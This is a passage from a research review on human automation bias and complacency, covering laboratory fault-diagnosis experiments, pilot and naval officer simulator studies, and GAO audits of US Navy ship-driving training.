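In the two Berlin experiments, people who had met false diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded, while those who had met missed alarms watched more closely but did not check diagnoses more. Bahner and colleagues conclude that operators judge each function of an aid separately, even when one device performs them all. In their experiment, people who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other.

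Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) make a similar distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associating wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. The pattern also fits Skitka's experiment with 144 students, where explaining the bias reduced commission errors but had no measurable effect on omission errors. In an earlier study, however, Muir and Moray found that distrust of one part of an automated system spread to other parts. People may generalise more when the parts seem closely connected, but the Berlin experiments did not vary how connected the parts seemed.

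Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for people to distrust only the function that has failed. Such selective distrust protects against disuse, since an operator who has stopped relying on the alarm can still benefit from accurate diagnoses. But it also means that a course has to include failures of every function operators depend on. On this evidence, practising for an autopilot disconnection would not prepare a pilot to question a route that the flight management system displays normally.

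Instructors also cannot stage a failure that nobody has foreseen. Airlines did not know to stage a false MCAS command before the Lion Air crash, and the Army added incidents like the Patriot shootdowns to its training only after they happened. These gaps would matter less if experiencing any one failure made people more suspicious of automation in general.

A later experiment with a similar process-control simulation tested participants a week after training. Each of the 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses or sometimes missed faults. In the three-hour test, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. Participants whose training aid had missed faults were still very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis.

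Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did, both in that experiment and among Skitka's 80 students. A trainer with time for only one kind of failure would probably prevent more errors by staging wrong diagnoses, unless missed faults are much more common or more dangerous in the trainees' job.

### How long the effect of one failure lasts

Most people who use a good aid will see it work correctly many times after it fails in training. To find out whether they then go back to their old habits, the Berlin group ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported in *Misuse of automation* (2010). The students practised diagnosing faults without the aid and had to pass a 45-minute test before taking part. The experimenters then introduced the aid, said that it was reliable but not perfect, and told the students to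 always cross-check it.

The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The experimenters told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could guess when the final fault was coming. The session actually ended after one block or four.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, with no earlier failure | Accepted it, after an earlier failure |
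|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Together, these results are the best evidence from the Berlin experiments that exposure prevents commission errors. Manzey and colleagues calculated a less than 3% probability that a gap this large would arise by chance, and a stricter exact test gives about 5%.

Almost the whole benefit in the combined figures came from the short sessions, in which students met the final wrong diagnosis after only five correct ones. In the long sessions, which had 20 correct diagnoses first, three students without an earlier failure accepted the wrong one, compared with two who had experienced a failure. Manzey and colleagues found no reliable effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and groups of 22 are too small to show that the benefit faded. But the long sessions are closer to real work,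 and taken alone they provide almost no evidence that exposure reduced wrong decisions.

The evidence on checking is more encouraging. In the long session, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap persisted through all four blocks, though it was fairly small because both groups checked a great deal. They may have done so because they had just spent hours learning to diagnose faults without help.

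Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. The early failure lowered their ratings sharply, and the ratings had still not recovered after five correct diagnoses. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure. In their account, each correct diagnosis raises trust, and people are tempted to skip more checks because skipping one usually has no bad consequence. A failure lowers trust and increases checking, and its effect is much stronger.

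Under this explanation, people should check less as their trust returns, but the students' clicks show that they were still checking almost everything near the end of the session. A trainer who had relied on a trust questionnaire at that point might have wrongly concluded that the training had stopped working. The students may have formed a routine while their trust was low and kept to it afterwards. If so, an exercise that makes people repeat the right checks after a failure could be more useful than one that only shocks them.

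Operators can also check an aid more for reasons unrelated to its record. In another Berlin experiment, students who had been awake for more than 20 hours opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% when rested, an increase as large as the one that followed an early failure. One of 16 tired students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis, compared with 7 of 16 who encountered it during the day. The tired students were probably compensating for their own unreliability. Some of the benefit of failure exposure may likewise come from people worrying more about making a mistake. If so, any reminder of the stakes might have some of the same effect.

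Of the students who were warned but unexposed, 20% accepted a wrong diagnosis in the experiment with 88 students and 44% did in the daytime sessions, even though the two groups had similar backgrounds, tasks and instructions. An evaluation of training therefore needs its own untrained comparison group, since an error rate taken from another study could make a useless course look effective.

### Looking without seeing

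Skitka, Mosier and Burdick suggested that people may make commission errors because they don't look for evidence against an aid's advice, or because they see it and discount it. Skitka's engine-fire experiment pointed to the first cause. The Berlin group could test this more directly, because AutoCAMS records what each person opened. In the first experiment in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper, 42 engineering students used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults, then misdiagnosed another. Of the 42 students using it, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the experimenters had warned them to check. Of the 14 without it, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

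Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Manzey and colleagues found that students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down at readings that contradicted it, while those who accepted it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

This suggests that some of the students had been checking the readings without paying attention to them. Timing alone cannot establish this, because a student who notices a contradiction will stop to think about it, so the extra time could be a result of noticing rather than its cause. In the experiment with 88 students, the Berlin group therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

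Of the eleven students who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, and one of these correctly reported the contradictory evidence but could not give a clear reason for ignoring it. The remaining four could not correctly report what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Among the 77 students who had rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the necessary readings.

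Three of the four students remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal flow. The students may have paid no attention to the reading, misread it as the value they expected, or adjusted their memory after making the decision. Questions asked afterwards can't separate these possibilities. An experimenter could better distinguish them by having people type in each value while it was still on the screen.

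Students accepted a wrong diagnosis 46 times in the three experiments that classified such errors. In about 19 of those cases they had opened all the evidence against it, so failing to look accounts for somewhat more than half of the errors. The proportion who had opened all the evidence ranged from about 3 of 17 in the missed-alarm experiment to 11 of 18 in the comparison of the three aids. This may partly be because the experimenters changed which readings they counted as needed.

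A course could therefore raise verification scores and still fail to prevent many wrong decisions. Clicks show how much evidence a person had available, but not how much of it they used. Rewarding trainees for opening every reading may teach them to open readings quickly and approve the diagnosis. A better exercise might require trainees to say what a reading should be if the diagnosis is right before looking at it. The Berlin experiments did not test this kind of exercise, which resembles the reasonableness checks the FAA recommends to pilots.

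People are also more likely to skip checks that take more effort. In the comparison of the three aids, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex. Two diagnoses fitted the same readings for the complex faults, so students had to adjust the system by hand and watch how it responded to tell which was right. Those with the most automated aid, which carried out repairs for them, were the most likely to skip this step. Trainers should therefore include some failures that only a laborious check will reveal.

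### The cost of more doubt

Exposure could also make people reject correct diagnoses. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues report how often this happened, so it isn't known whether exposed students made fewer wrong decisions overall.

Even a small rise in such mistakes could outweigh the benefit of exposure. In the experiment with 88 students, an early failure led people to reject an additional 16% of wrong diagnoses. In the long session, the aid was right 20 times for each final error. By the condition given earlier for training to reduce total errors, exposure would do more harm than good in that session if it also led students to reject more than about 0.8% of the correct diagnoses, or 1 in 125. They probably stayed below this limit, because anyone who checks the AutoCAMS readings properly can tell whether a diagnosis is correct. A doctor with an ambiguous scan can't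 be as certain, so experiencing a failure could more easily lead to disuse of the aid.

Students who had experienced an early automation failure opened more of the necessary readings than the other students but did not take measurably longer to decide.

It is also hard to choose how often the aid should fail in training. In the missed-alarm experiment, the aid missed two of ten faults in training and two of 14 in the test, so the exposed students began the test with roughly the right expectation. An aid in service may fail once in thousands of uses. At that rate, most training sessions would include no failures, but a failure every few minutes would make the aid seem less reliable than it is. Instructors can tell trainees the real failure rate, but the Berlin experiments did not test whether people then adjust how much they check.

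### The 2010 verdict

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. This is surprising because Manzey's group had reported two years earlier that exposing trainees to automation failures was an effective countermeasure. The two statements are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate".

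None of the methods tested reduced errors to zero in every group. Two of 11 students missed an unannounced fault even though they had experienced two such failures in training, and two of 44 participants accepted a wrong diagnosis after encountering one earlier in the session. Skitka's students followed 43% of the wrong directives even after receiving an explanation of the bias.

Training did reduce errors in these experiments. Exposure to automation failures cut omission errors at the first missed alarm from 8 of 10 people to 2 of 11, and commission errors in the larger experiment from 9 of 44 to 2 of 44. The reduction in omission errors is especially useful because explaining the bias had not measurably reduced them. Manzey and colleagues (2012) recommend considering experience of failures when training operators to use decision aids.

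These results also fit the remark about simple practice. The unexposed students had all practised with the aid, but it had always worked. According to the Berlin group's account of how trust develops, such practice makes complacency worse because every correct diagnosis is a small reward for not checking. The Patriot drills in which the computer identified every track correctly had the same defect. Practice and failure exposure can take the same number of hours on the same simulator, so a training record that lists only hours won't show which one an operator has had.

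Exposure to failures does not always reduce automation bias either. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy repeatedly encountered its mistakes and estimated its error rate quite well, but still often accepted its wrong labels. This may be because their own mistakes harmed only imaginary patients. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, a missed fault drives the cabin out of its safe range and a wrong repair order gives the operator more work. If an aid's failures have no consequences in an exercise, trainees may learn that they can ignore them.

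The evidence against the stronger reading of the verdict is still thin. The reduction in omission errors was found in 21 students and the reduction in commission errors in 88, all at one laboratory. The students experienced the failures on the day of the test and had used the aid for a few hours at most, whereas Manzey and colleagues point out that at work such effects develop over months and years. If students regained their trust after about 20 correct diagnoses following a failure, a pilot who experiences one staged failure a year has time to regain it long before the next. The students kept checking the aid for two hours even as their trust returned, but these experiments don't show whether a pilot would do the same.

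## Simulator studies of working pilots and naval officers

The students in the laboratory experiments had used their aid for a few hours at most. Airline pilots use such aids for years, nearly always with good results. Pilots could be warier than students because they know how serious a mistake can be, or more trusting because the aid has so rarely failed. A few simulator studies directly measured how much professionals defer to their aids. Others measured skills that airlines and navies hope will protect against such deference, such as hand flying and critical thinking.

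### Pilots held to account

In 1998 the psychologists Mosier, Skitka and Heers published a study of pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. The experimenters varied how accountable they held the pilots, but this made no significant difference to performance.

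Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues and less likely to make errors. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and, as in the 1996 study by Burdick and colleagues, careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. On this evidence, an airline doesn't make pilots feel accountable by telling them they will have to answer for their decisions.

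Holding participants accountable had worked better in the flight simulation that Skitka's group published in 2000. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and to examiners, so making them answer to an experimenter as well may add little.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions tended to remember cues that had never appeared but that they would have expected to see. In a later study, the same group called this "phantom memory" and linked it to a false engine-fire message. In the simulator study that Aviation Today describes, such a message led nearly every pilot to shut down an engine. A pilot with a phantom memory could sincerely recall a second sign of fire that was never there.

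In a debriefing, a pilot may give an honest but wrong account of what he checked. If he believes he confirmed the fire, he has no reason to do anything differently next time. A recording of the instruments would help him and his instructor more than his recollection.

Equipment may matter more than instructions. Aviation Today cites a separate experiment in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. That gap is 50 percentage points, whereas explaining automation bias to Skitka's students lowered the share of wrong directives they followed by 21 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and people.

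### The same warning given to airline crews

Mosier (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, used the methods of the student experiments with professional crews in an aircraft cockpit. Neither explicit training about automation bias nor display prompts to verify automated information had a measurable effect. Having a second pilot did not remove the bias either, and crews still had phantom memories of the false engine fire.

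This is the most direct test of bias training on working pilots, and the result is discouraging. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had found that similar training reduced commission errors among students. Pilots may have gained less because they already knew the lesson, as their questionnaire answers after the false engine fire had shown, and hearing it again might not have changed what they did under pressure. Another possibility is that the training helped modestly but the study was too small to detect it, since professional crews are hard to recruit in large numbers.

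Pilots' performance on a control flight and the importance of the event both predicted how well they performed on the experimental flights. The first result suggests that vigilance differs from pilot to pilot and that a short course doesn't change it much. As for the second, if crews watch most closely what could hurt them, they are using limited attention sensibly, and an evaluator who counts every missed event equally will exaggerate the danger. But pilots misremembered the evidence about an engine fire, and few events matter more than that.

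### Teaching naval officers to doubt a conclusion

*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes a course developed under TADMUS, the Navy's programme on decisions under stress. The researchers interviewed serving officers and studied nine incidents in which an officer had to decide whether to fire on a contact whose intentions were unclear. They then built the course largely around what experienced officers did differently from less experienced ones.

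The first part teaches officers to build a story around their assessment. An officer who thinks an aircraft is hostile works out what should already have happened and what should happen next if that is true. The officer then compares the story with the observations and tries to explain whatever doesn't fit. Each explanation rests on an assumption, and if the story needs too many implausible ones, the officer tries a different story. Meanwhile, the officer prepares in case the assessment is wrong.

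One incident in the course took place in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared at close range, flew towards a US ship, ignored radio warnings and then began to circle. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors, suspected an attack, but could explain the circling only by supposing that the attacker's radar had broken. The captain correctly supposed that it was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, making a poor attempt at the triangular pattern that signals a return to the fleet. Both explanations required a broken instrument, but an attacker without radar was unlikely to circle in plain view.

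The second part covers what officers must be able to explain for the story of an attack to be complete, including why the enemy would attack now, why it would target this ship and use this aircraft, and how it found the ship. Less experienced officers often considered only a contact's speed, height, range and heading. If an aircraft turns towards a ship and speeds up when it is too far away to have detected the ship, the turn must have another explanation, even though it looks hostile.

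The third part exposes hidden assumptions. The instructor tells the class that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be wrong, although everything they observed is true, and asks how that could be. When someone offers an explanation, the instructor says the crystal ball has ruled it out and asks for another. Cohen and colleagues report that after about half an hour of this, officers began to look for exceptions without prompting.

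Another of the incidents shows the value of the method. A slow, low-flying aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran without answering its identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. The air-defence officer tried to explain why an attacker would fly so slowly. The aircraft was not flying a search pattern, its radar was silent, and it was not heading directly for the ship. The only remaining explanation was that its crew planned to shoot blind, which he thought implausible. He also knew that friendly crews sometimes switched off their IFF near hostile territory and forgot to switch it back on. He held fire and warned the aircraft with his fire-control radar, and it immediately identified itself as friendly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also got no IFF reply. Thinking of an innocent reason for the silence might have led them to wait, if they had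 time.

The last part of the course teaches officers to deliberate only if they can safely delay, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or doesn't fit a pattern. Otherwise they should act at once. Experienced officers estimated the time available more precisely. They asked at what range this enemy had actually fired in the past, whereas less experienced officers were ready to shoot once the ship came within the nominal range of the contact's weapons. This training partly answers Admiral Crowe's point, made after the Vincennes shootdown, that officers can't double-check everything in a battle.

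### What the trained officers did better

Cohen and colleagues ran two trials. At the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, they compared 40 officers who took a 90-minute version of the course with 20 who heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. At the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, they tested 35 officers, only about half of whom were in the Navy, before and after two training sessions of two hours each.

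In the tests, each officer watched a simulated air and sea picture on a computer. The experimenters paused it three times and asked written questions about one contact.

| Average per pause | Newport, untrained | Newport, trained | Monterey, before | Monterey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence identified | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Explanations offered for conflicting evidence | 0.40 | 0.68 | 2.57 | 3.25 |
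| Possible assessments listed | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

All the Monterey gains were statistically reliable, but at Newport only the gain in conflicting evidence was. The Newport result is still more convincing, because Monterey had no comparison group and its officers may have improved simply by taking the test twice. The Monterey officers produced more ideas on the second test, and their arguments stayed about as good. A retired naval officer who didn't know which test each argument came from gave those from the second an average of 5.4 out of 10, against 5.3 for the first.

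The same retired officer had designed the scenarios, and his own assessments were the standard for accuracy. In one Newport scenario, 77% of trained officers agreed with him, compared with 43% of untrained ones. In one Monterey scenario, agreement rose from 60% to 81%, though the rise was reliable only at the first pause. Each trial also had a second scenario, in which training made no difference. If equal numbers took each Newport scenario, the average gain across the two was about 17 percentage points, half the headline figure of 34.

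Trained officers also agreed with one another more, but the effect was smaller than Cohen and colleagues claim. Their measure of disagreement fell from 0.31 to 0.22 at Monterey, which is a drop of 29%, not the 41% they report. Consensus is also a poor guide to accuracy, since almost nobody on the Vincennes disputed the mistaken identification of the airliner as an F-14.

Teaching officers to doubt could make them too slow to defend their ship. Cohen and colleagues mention the frigate USS Stark, which Iraqi missiles hit in 1987, as an example of the opposite mistake to the one made on the Vincennes. In the Newport scenario where training improved accuracy, an approaching aircraft might have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Trained officers were less inclined than untrained officers to treat it as hostile and more inclined to offer help, although neither difference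 was quite statistically reliable. The expert agreed with the trained officers. To find out whether training had made officers too trusting, the experimenters would also have needed a scenario in which the rescue was a cover for an attack.

Trained officers were no less confident in their preferred assessment than untrained officers, and 13% of them made contingency plans for engaging the contact at each pause, compared with 6% of the untrained. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found in an Army trial that similar training neither lowered officers' confidence nor made them oversensitive to information. But an officer who is confident when answering a questionnaire during a pause in the simulation may still hesitate when an aircraft is closing on the ship.

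These trials did not measure deference to an aid, because the simulator marked nearly every contact as unknown and so gave officers no wrong label to accept or reject. Officers were also asked to list conflicting evidence, which tests whether they can find it when told to look. People who defer to an aid often fail to look at all. The trials therefore show better general reasoning, with some evidence of better decisions.

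The reasoning could also apply to automation, because a computer's classification is a conclusion that might be wrong. Cohen and colleagues report adapting the course for helicopter crews who use a decision aid. That version taught crews to monitor how reliable the aid's conclusions were and to decide how much to rely on it based on the stakes and the time available. Cohen and colleagues call the application successful but give no error rates.

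Officers' ratings of the course did not reflect how much they had learned: the average was 3.7 out of 5 at both schools, although the longer Monterey version had clearer effects.

### Emergencies that pilots expect

Unlike the naval officers, who didn't know which contact they would be asked about, airline pilots in recurrent training often know exactly what is coming. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether this affects how well pilots respond in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies that airlines already train for, both in the familiar form and unexpectedly. The pilots responded well and consistently to the familiar versions, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came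 as a surprise.

The outcome here was the ability to recognise an emergency and respond to it. A pilot who handles a fault badly when surprised has not necessarily deferred to the automation. But the result casts doubt on training records, since a pilot can pass every check by recalling a rehearsed response and still be slow to recognise the same problem on an ordinary flight.

In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested whether less predictable training helps pilots handle surprises. Twenty pilots practised handling control problems in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised with predictable, repetitive exercises, and ten practised the same problems in varied, less predictable scenarios. The second group took longer to identify the problems during practice but understood and handled a surprise problem better in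 the final test.

This result supports the FAA's advice to include unexpected exercises, and suggests that instructors should not judge such sessions by how smoothly they go. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because the pilots had to work out why the aircraft was handling badly, and no aid was giving them false advice. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because each group had only ten pilots.

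### When the alerting system stays silent

Another of Casner's studies, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), came closer to testing for omission errors. It put 16 airline pilots through about five hours of tests in a 747-400 simulator. Without telling the pilots, the researchers switched off the warnings that normally announce instrument failures. In three separate events, they then made the pilot's own altimeter lag, skewed his heading indicator and made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

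| Pilots out of 16 | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Visibly cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or neared a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

The pilots noticed something wrong in 47 of 48 cases without any alert, while Skitka's students missed 41% of the events their aid failed to announce. This comparison somewhat overstates the pilots' advantage, because the faults were on instruments they were already using and pilots in an experiment have reason to expect trouble.

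Five pilots did not visibly cross-check the faulty altimeter, although another one in the cockpit was correct, and all five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. So did seven of the 11 who did cross-check. Looking at the other altimeters helped, but many pilots looked too late or didn't act on what they saw. The observers probably undercounted cross-checks slightly, since they relied on comments and head movements and would have missed a quick glance.

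The altimeter failure also shows how a simple lesson to distrust automation could backfire. The flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer, gave guidance that would have kept the aircraft at the right altitude, but twelve pilots disregarded it and followed the faulty altimeter. This was closer to disuse of automation than to deference to it. A pilot who had learned always to believe the instruments over the computer would have made the same mistake. A better rule would have been to compare the altimeter with the others.

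In the airspeed failure, which resembled the one on Air France 447, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as a warning. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings, and the other half had between four and 13 before they resolved the problem. The pilots could not find the correct speed by cross-checking, because every airspeed display was wrong. They needed to know which combination of pitch and thrust would keep the aircraft flying safely.

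Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures, as the 2013 study had implied. Because the comparison involved so few pilots and relied on their own reports of their training, it could easily have missed a real benefit, but it does show that some practice does not guarantee good performance.

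### Wandering attention

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, about 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without it.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure. The correlation was strong (0.76), though it comes from 16 pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who habitually let their minds drift while the automation flies lose the ability to sort out an abnormal event. It could equally be that less able pilots find it harder to concentrate.

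If the first explanation is right, training pilots to monitor actively would help them keep their diagnostic skill as well as catch more errors. Casner and colleagues recommend exploring such training but question whether people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails. Hawley had the same doubt about Patriot crews. Pilots' minds wander less while they fly by hand, but these results don't show that they pay closer attention after switching the autopilot back on.

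### Flying by hand after years of automation

Casner's 16 pilots controlled the aircraft fairly well without the autopilot. On the approach, they met nearly all their course, speed and altitude targets. They did worst on speed after abandoning a landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and two of 32 in the other. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two practised with the flight director off as well. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots who have learned instrument scanning and aircraft control well keep those skills through long periods of little practice, though they get somewhat rusty.

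*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues in Munich, was published the same year and was less reassuring. It tested 57 pilots whom the airline had scheduled as part of their normal duties, all but two of them chosen at random. Casner's pilots had volunteered, and volunteers may be better than average at hand flying.

Each pilot in the Munich study flew a simulated early-morning approach. After a first attempt at landing, a planned failure disabled the autopilot, and the pilot had to follow the instrument landing beams to the runway by hand, without a flight director. Licensing standards allow a deviation of up to one "dot" on the display. Seven of 27 long-haul captains (26%) exceeded that limit at some point, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers (7%).

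Practice is a plausible reason the captains failed more often. The first officers had each made about 17 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with three to four for the captains. The first officers had also practised manual flying in their recent simulator sessions, while the captains' sessions had concentrated on decisions. But the captains were 20 years older on average and flew the Airbus A340, which is over four times heavier than the first officers' A320, and the study can't separate these causes. A gap in failures this large could have arisen by chance about 7% of the time, although the captains' deviations from the ideal path were clearly larger.

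Other research that Haslbeck and colleagues review suggests that practice affects manual flying skill. Ebbatson found in 2009 that manual performance depended more on flying in the few weeks before a test than on total career hours. Veillette found in 1995 that pilots accustomed to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal path than pilots of conventional aircraft.

All these studies measured the ability to take over after the automation had stopped. The experimenters decided to disconnect it, so the results don't show whether pilots with better manual skills would be quicker to disconnect an autopilot that was making an error. The CAA argued that pilots who are out of practice are reluctant to disconnect. In a 2008 study by Gillen, however, pilots rated their flying more highly than their performance in the simulator justified. If pilots don't realise how rusty they are, lack of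 confidence is less likely to stop them from taking over. A direct test would leave an autopilot engaged while it made a subtle error and measure how long practised and unpractised pilots took to intervene.

### Keeping track of the route

The more serious losses in Casner's study were in navigation. The pilots had to fly an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing using radio beacons and paper charts, without the flight management computer. Only one of the 16 did so without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. All 16 had practised navigating by beacon in their early training, but none still practised it.

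The pilots could still work the radios, but they made mistakes because they didn't keep referring to the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next. Pilots need the same habits to check a flight management computer, since they can't recognise a wrong turn without knowing where the aircraft should be going. The crew at Cali didn't make this check. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots.

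These results give airlines a reason to have pilots practise navigation as well as hand flying. Casner and colleagues recommend practising the mental skills more often, in flight or in recurrent training, and cite good evidence that computer-based simulators could help maintain them.

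## Audits and surveys of training in service

The simulator studies of working pilots and naval officers each tested 60 people or fewer. Finding out whether training works across a whole navy or airline industry requires testing and observing people in service. Government auditors have examined how the US Navy and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) do this, and the airlines' trade association has surveyed thousands of pilots.

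### The Navy's test of its ship drivers

After the 2017 collisions, the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School devised a ship-driving test and gave it to 164 officers from January to March 2018. All had recently qualified as officer of the deck on their first posting at sea. Three inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command scored each test. According to GAO, the standards covered navigation systems, the collision rules, running a bridge team and getting through heavy traffic.

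The inspectors found significant problems with 29 of the officers (18%) and had some concerns about another 108 (66%). School officials told GAO that the 29 probably should not have qualified, because they broke fundamental rules of ship driving, among other faults.

All 164 had nevertheless satisfied their captains. Once an officer had completed a list of required experiences, the captain used his or her own judgment to decide whether the officer was ready. In one of GAO's group discussions, junior officers said they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea. Qualification was therefore weak evidence of competence, and the Navy would have learned little about its training by counting qualified officers.

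### Why the follow-up tests settle little

By July 2019 the school had given the test to 38 more officers, at the start of the advanced course that follows a first posting. They did no better than the officers tested in 2018. But they had taken the basic course in 2017, before the Navy changed it, and had not taken the new ship-driving course, so their results can't be used to judge whether the new training works.

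Navy officials said the only change for these 38 was a greater awareness of the importance of safe ship driving. GAO found it concerning that this had not improved their skills, and the result resembles the weak effect of warnings in the laboratory. But the sample was small. At the 2018 rate, about seven of the 38 would be expected to have significant problems, compared with three or four if the true rate had halved. A difference that small could easily arise by chance.

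The other comparison seems more favorable to the new training. In May and July 2018 the school tested 18 people who had completed a trial version of its four-week Junior Officer of the Deck course. None had served at sea, but in some cases they outperformed qualified officers of the deck who had more than a year's experience at sea.

GAO gives no scores for the 18, so the size of their advantage is unknown. The 18 had trained recently, while the officers at sea had taken their course long before. The school had also designed the test, taught the course and judged the results. The standard of comparison was low, since inspectors had concerns about more than four in five of the qualified officers. The trial suggests that four weeks of concentrated practice can teach the skills in the test, but it does not show whether graduates keep them after a posting at sea.

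The Navy also cited ten years of experience with littoral combat ships, whose simulator training it had copied. It said officers from these ships had in many cases handled ships better than other officers. That comparison has a similar weakness, because the two groups served on different ships with different crews and schedules.

A fairer evaluation would give the 2018 test to officers who had taken the new courses and then served at sea. GAO calculated that the first graduates of the Junior Officer of the Deck course would not return from their first posting until at least mid-fiscal year 2022, and graduates of its longer replacement not until mid-fiscal year 2024. But the Navy planned to stop using the test before then and rely on a new check that would affect officers' careers. GAO objected that the new results could not be compared with those from 2018 because of differences in content,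 difficulty and opportunities for extra help.

Senior officials said it could take 16 years or more to know whether the changes had made commanding officers better at ship driving, because officers take about that long to reach command. An officer who took the new course in June 2019 would reach command in about 2035, after taking many other courses and serving on several ships, so it would be hard to attribute the result to the first course. GAO replied that most officers leave the Navy before rising above the junior posts, and that junior officers do most of the ship driving. The Navy could therefore learn much of what it needed to know within a few years.

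### What the Navy did next

GAO made four recommendations, and its GAO web page for the audit now lists all of them as implemented.

| GAO's recommendation | The Navy's response |
|---|---|
| Regularly collect officers' views of their training from across the fleet | Introduced three surveys between October 2022 and February 2023, for officers at different career stages |
| Keep testing officers of the deck, using large enough samples | Ran a second fleet-wide test in April 2020, then moved testing into ten career checks, all in place by March 2022 |
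| Give captains standard criteria for qualifying officers of the deck | Added criteria to its career manual in December 2019 and sent captains more guidance in 2020 and 2021 |
| Plan how to use the data in officers' logbooks | Built a program called SEXTANT, which had compared logged experience with test performance for over 1,400 officers by February 2024 |

Before the surveys, the school had asked students for their opinions at the end of a course but had not followed up with them once they were on their ships. In 19 of GAO's 24 group discussions, officers said that junior officers had trouble applying what they had learned, partly because of the time that passed before they used it.

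In its career checks, the Navy now assesses more than 1,500 officers a year on their performance as officer of the deck. After discussions with GAO, the Navy scheduled the checks before any new training at each stage, so they show what officers have retained from earlier courses and time at sea.

GAO's update gives no scores from the April 2020 test or the later checks, so it does not show whether officers have improved. The 2020 test probably came too early to show much, since the first 48 students finished the Junior Officer of the Deck course only in July 2019. "Implemented" means the Navy has adopted ways to measure its training. That is progress, because in 2010 the Navy agreed to GAO's request to measure how training affected officers' performance but didn't do it.

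SEXTANT could help show how much experience officers need, and the Navy has used it to set the hours of bridge watch required to qualify. SEXTANT can't easily show that experience causes better performance, because captains may give their best junior officers more time on the bridge. The test scores measure how well officers drive ships, not how much they defer to automation. GAO's account of the standards includes knowledge of navigation systems but not the ability to notice when one is wrong.

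### The inspector general's audit of airline training

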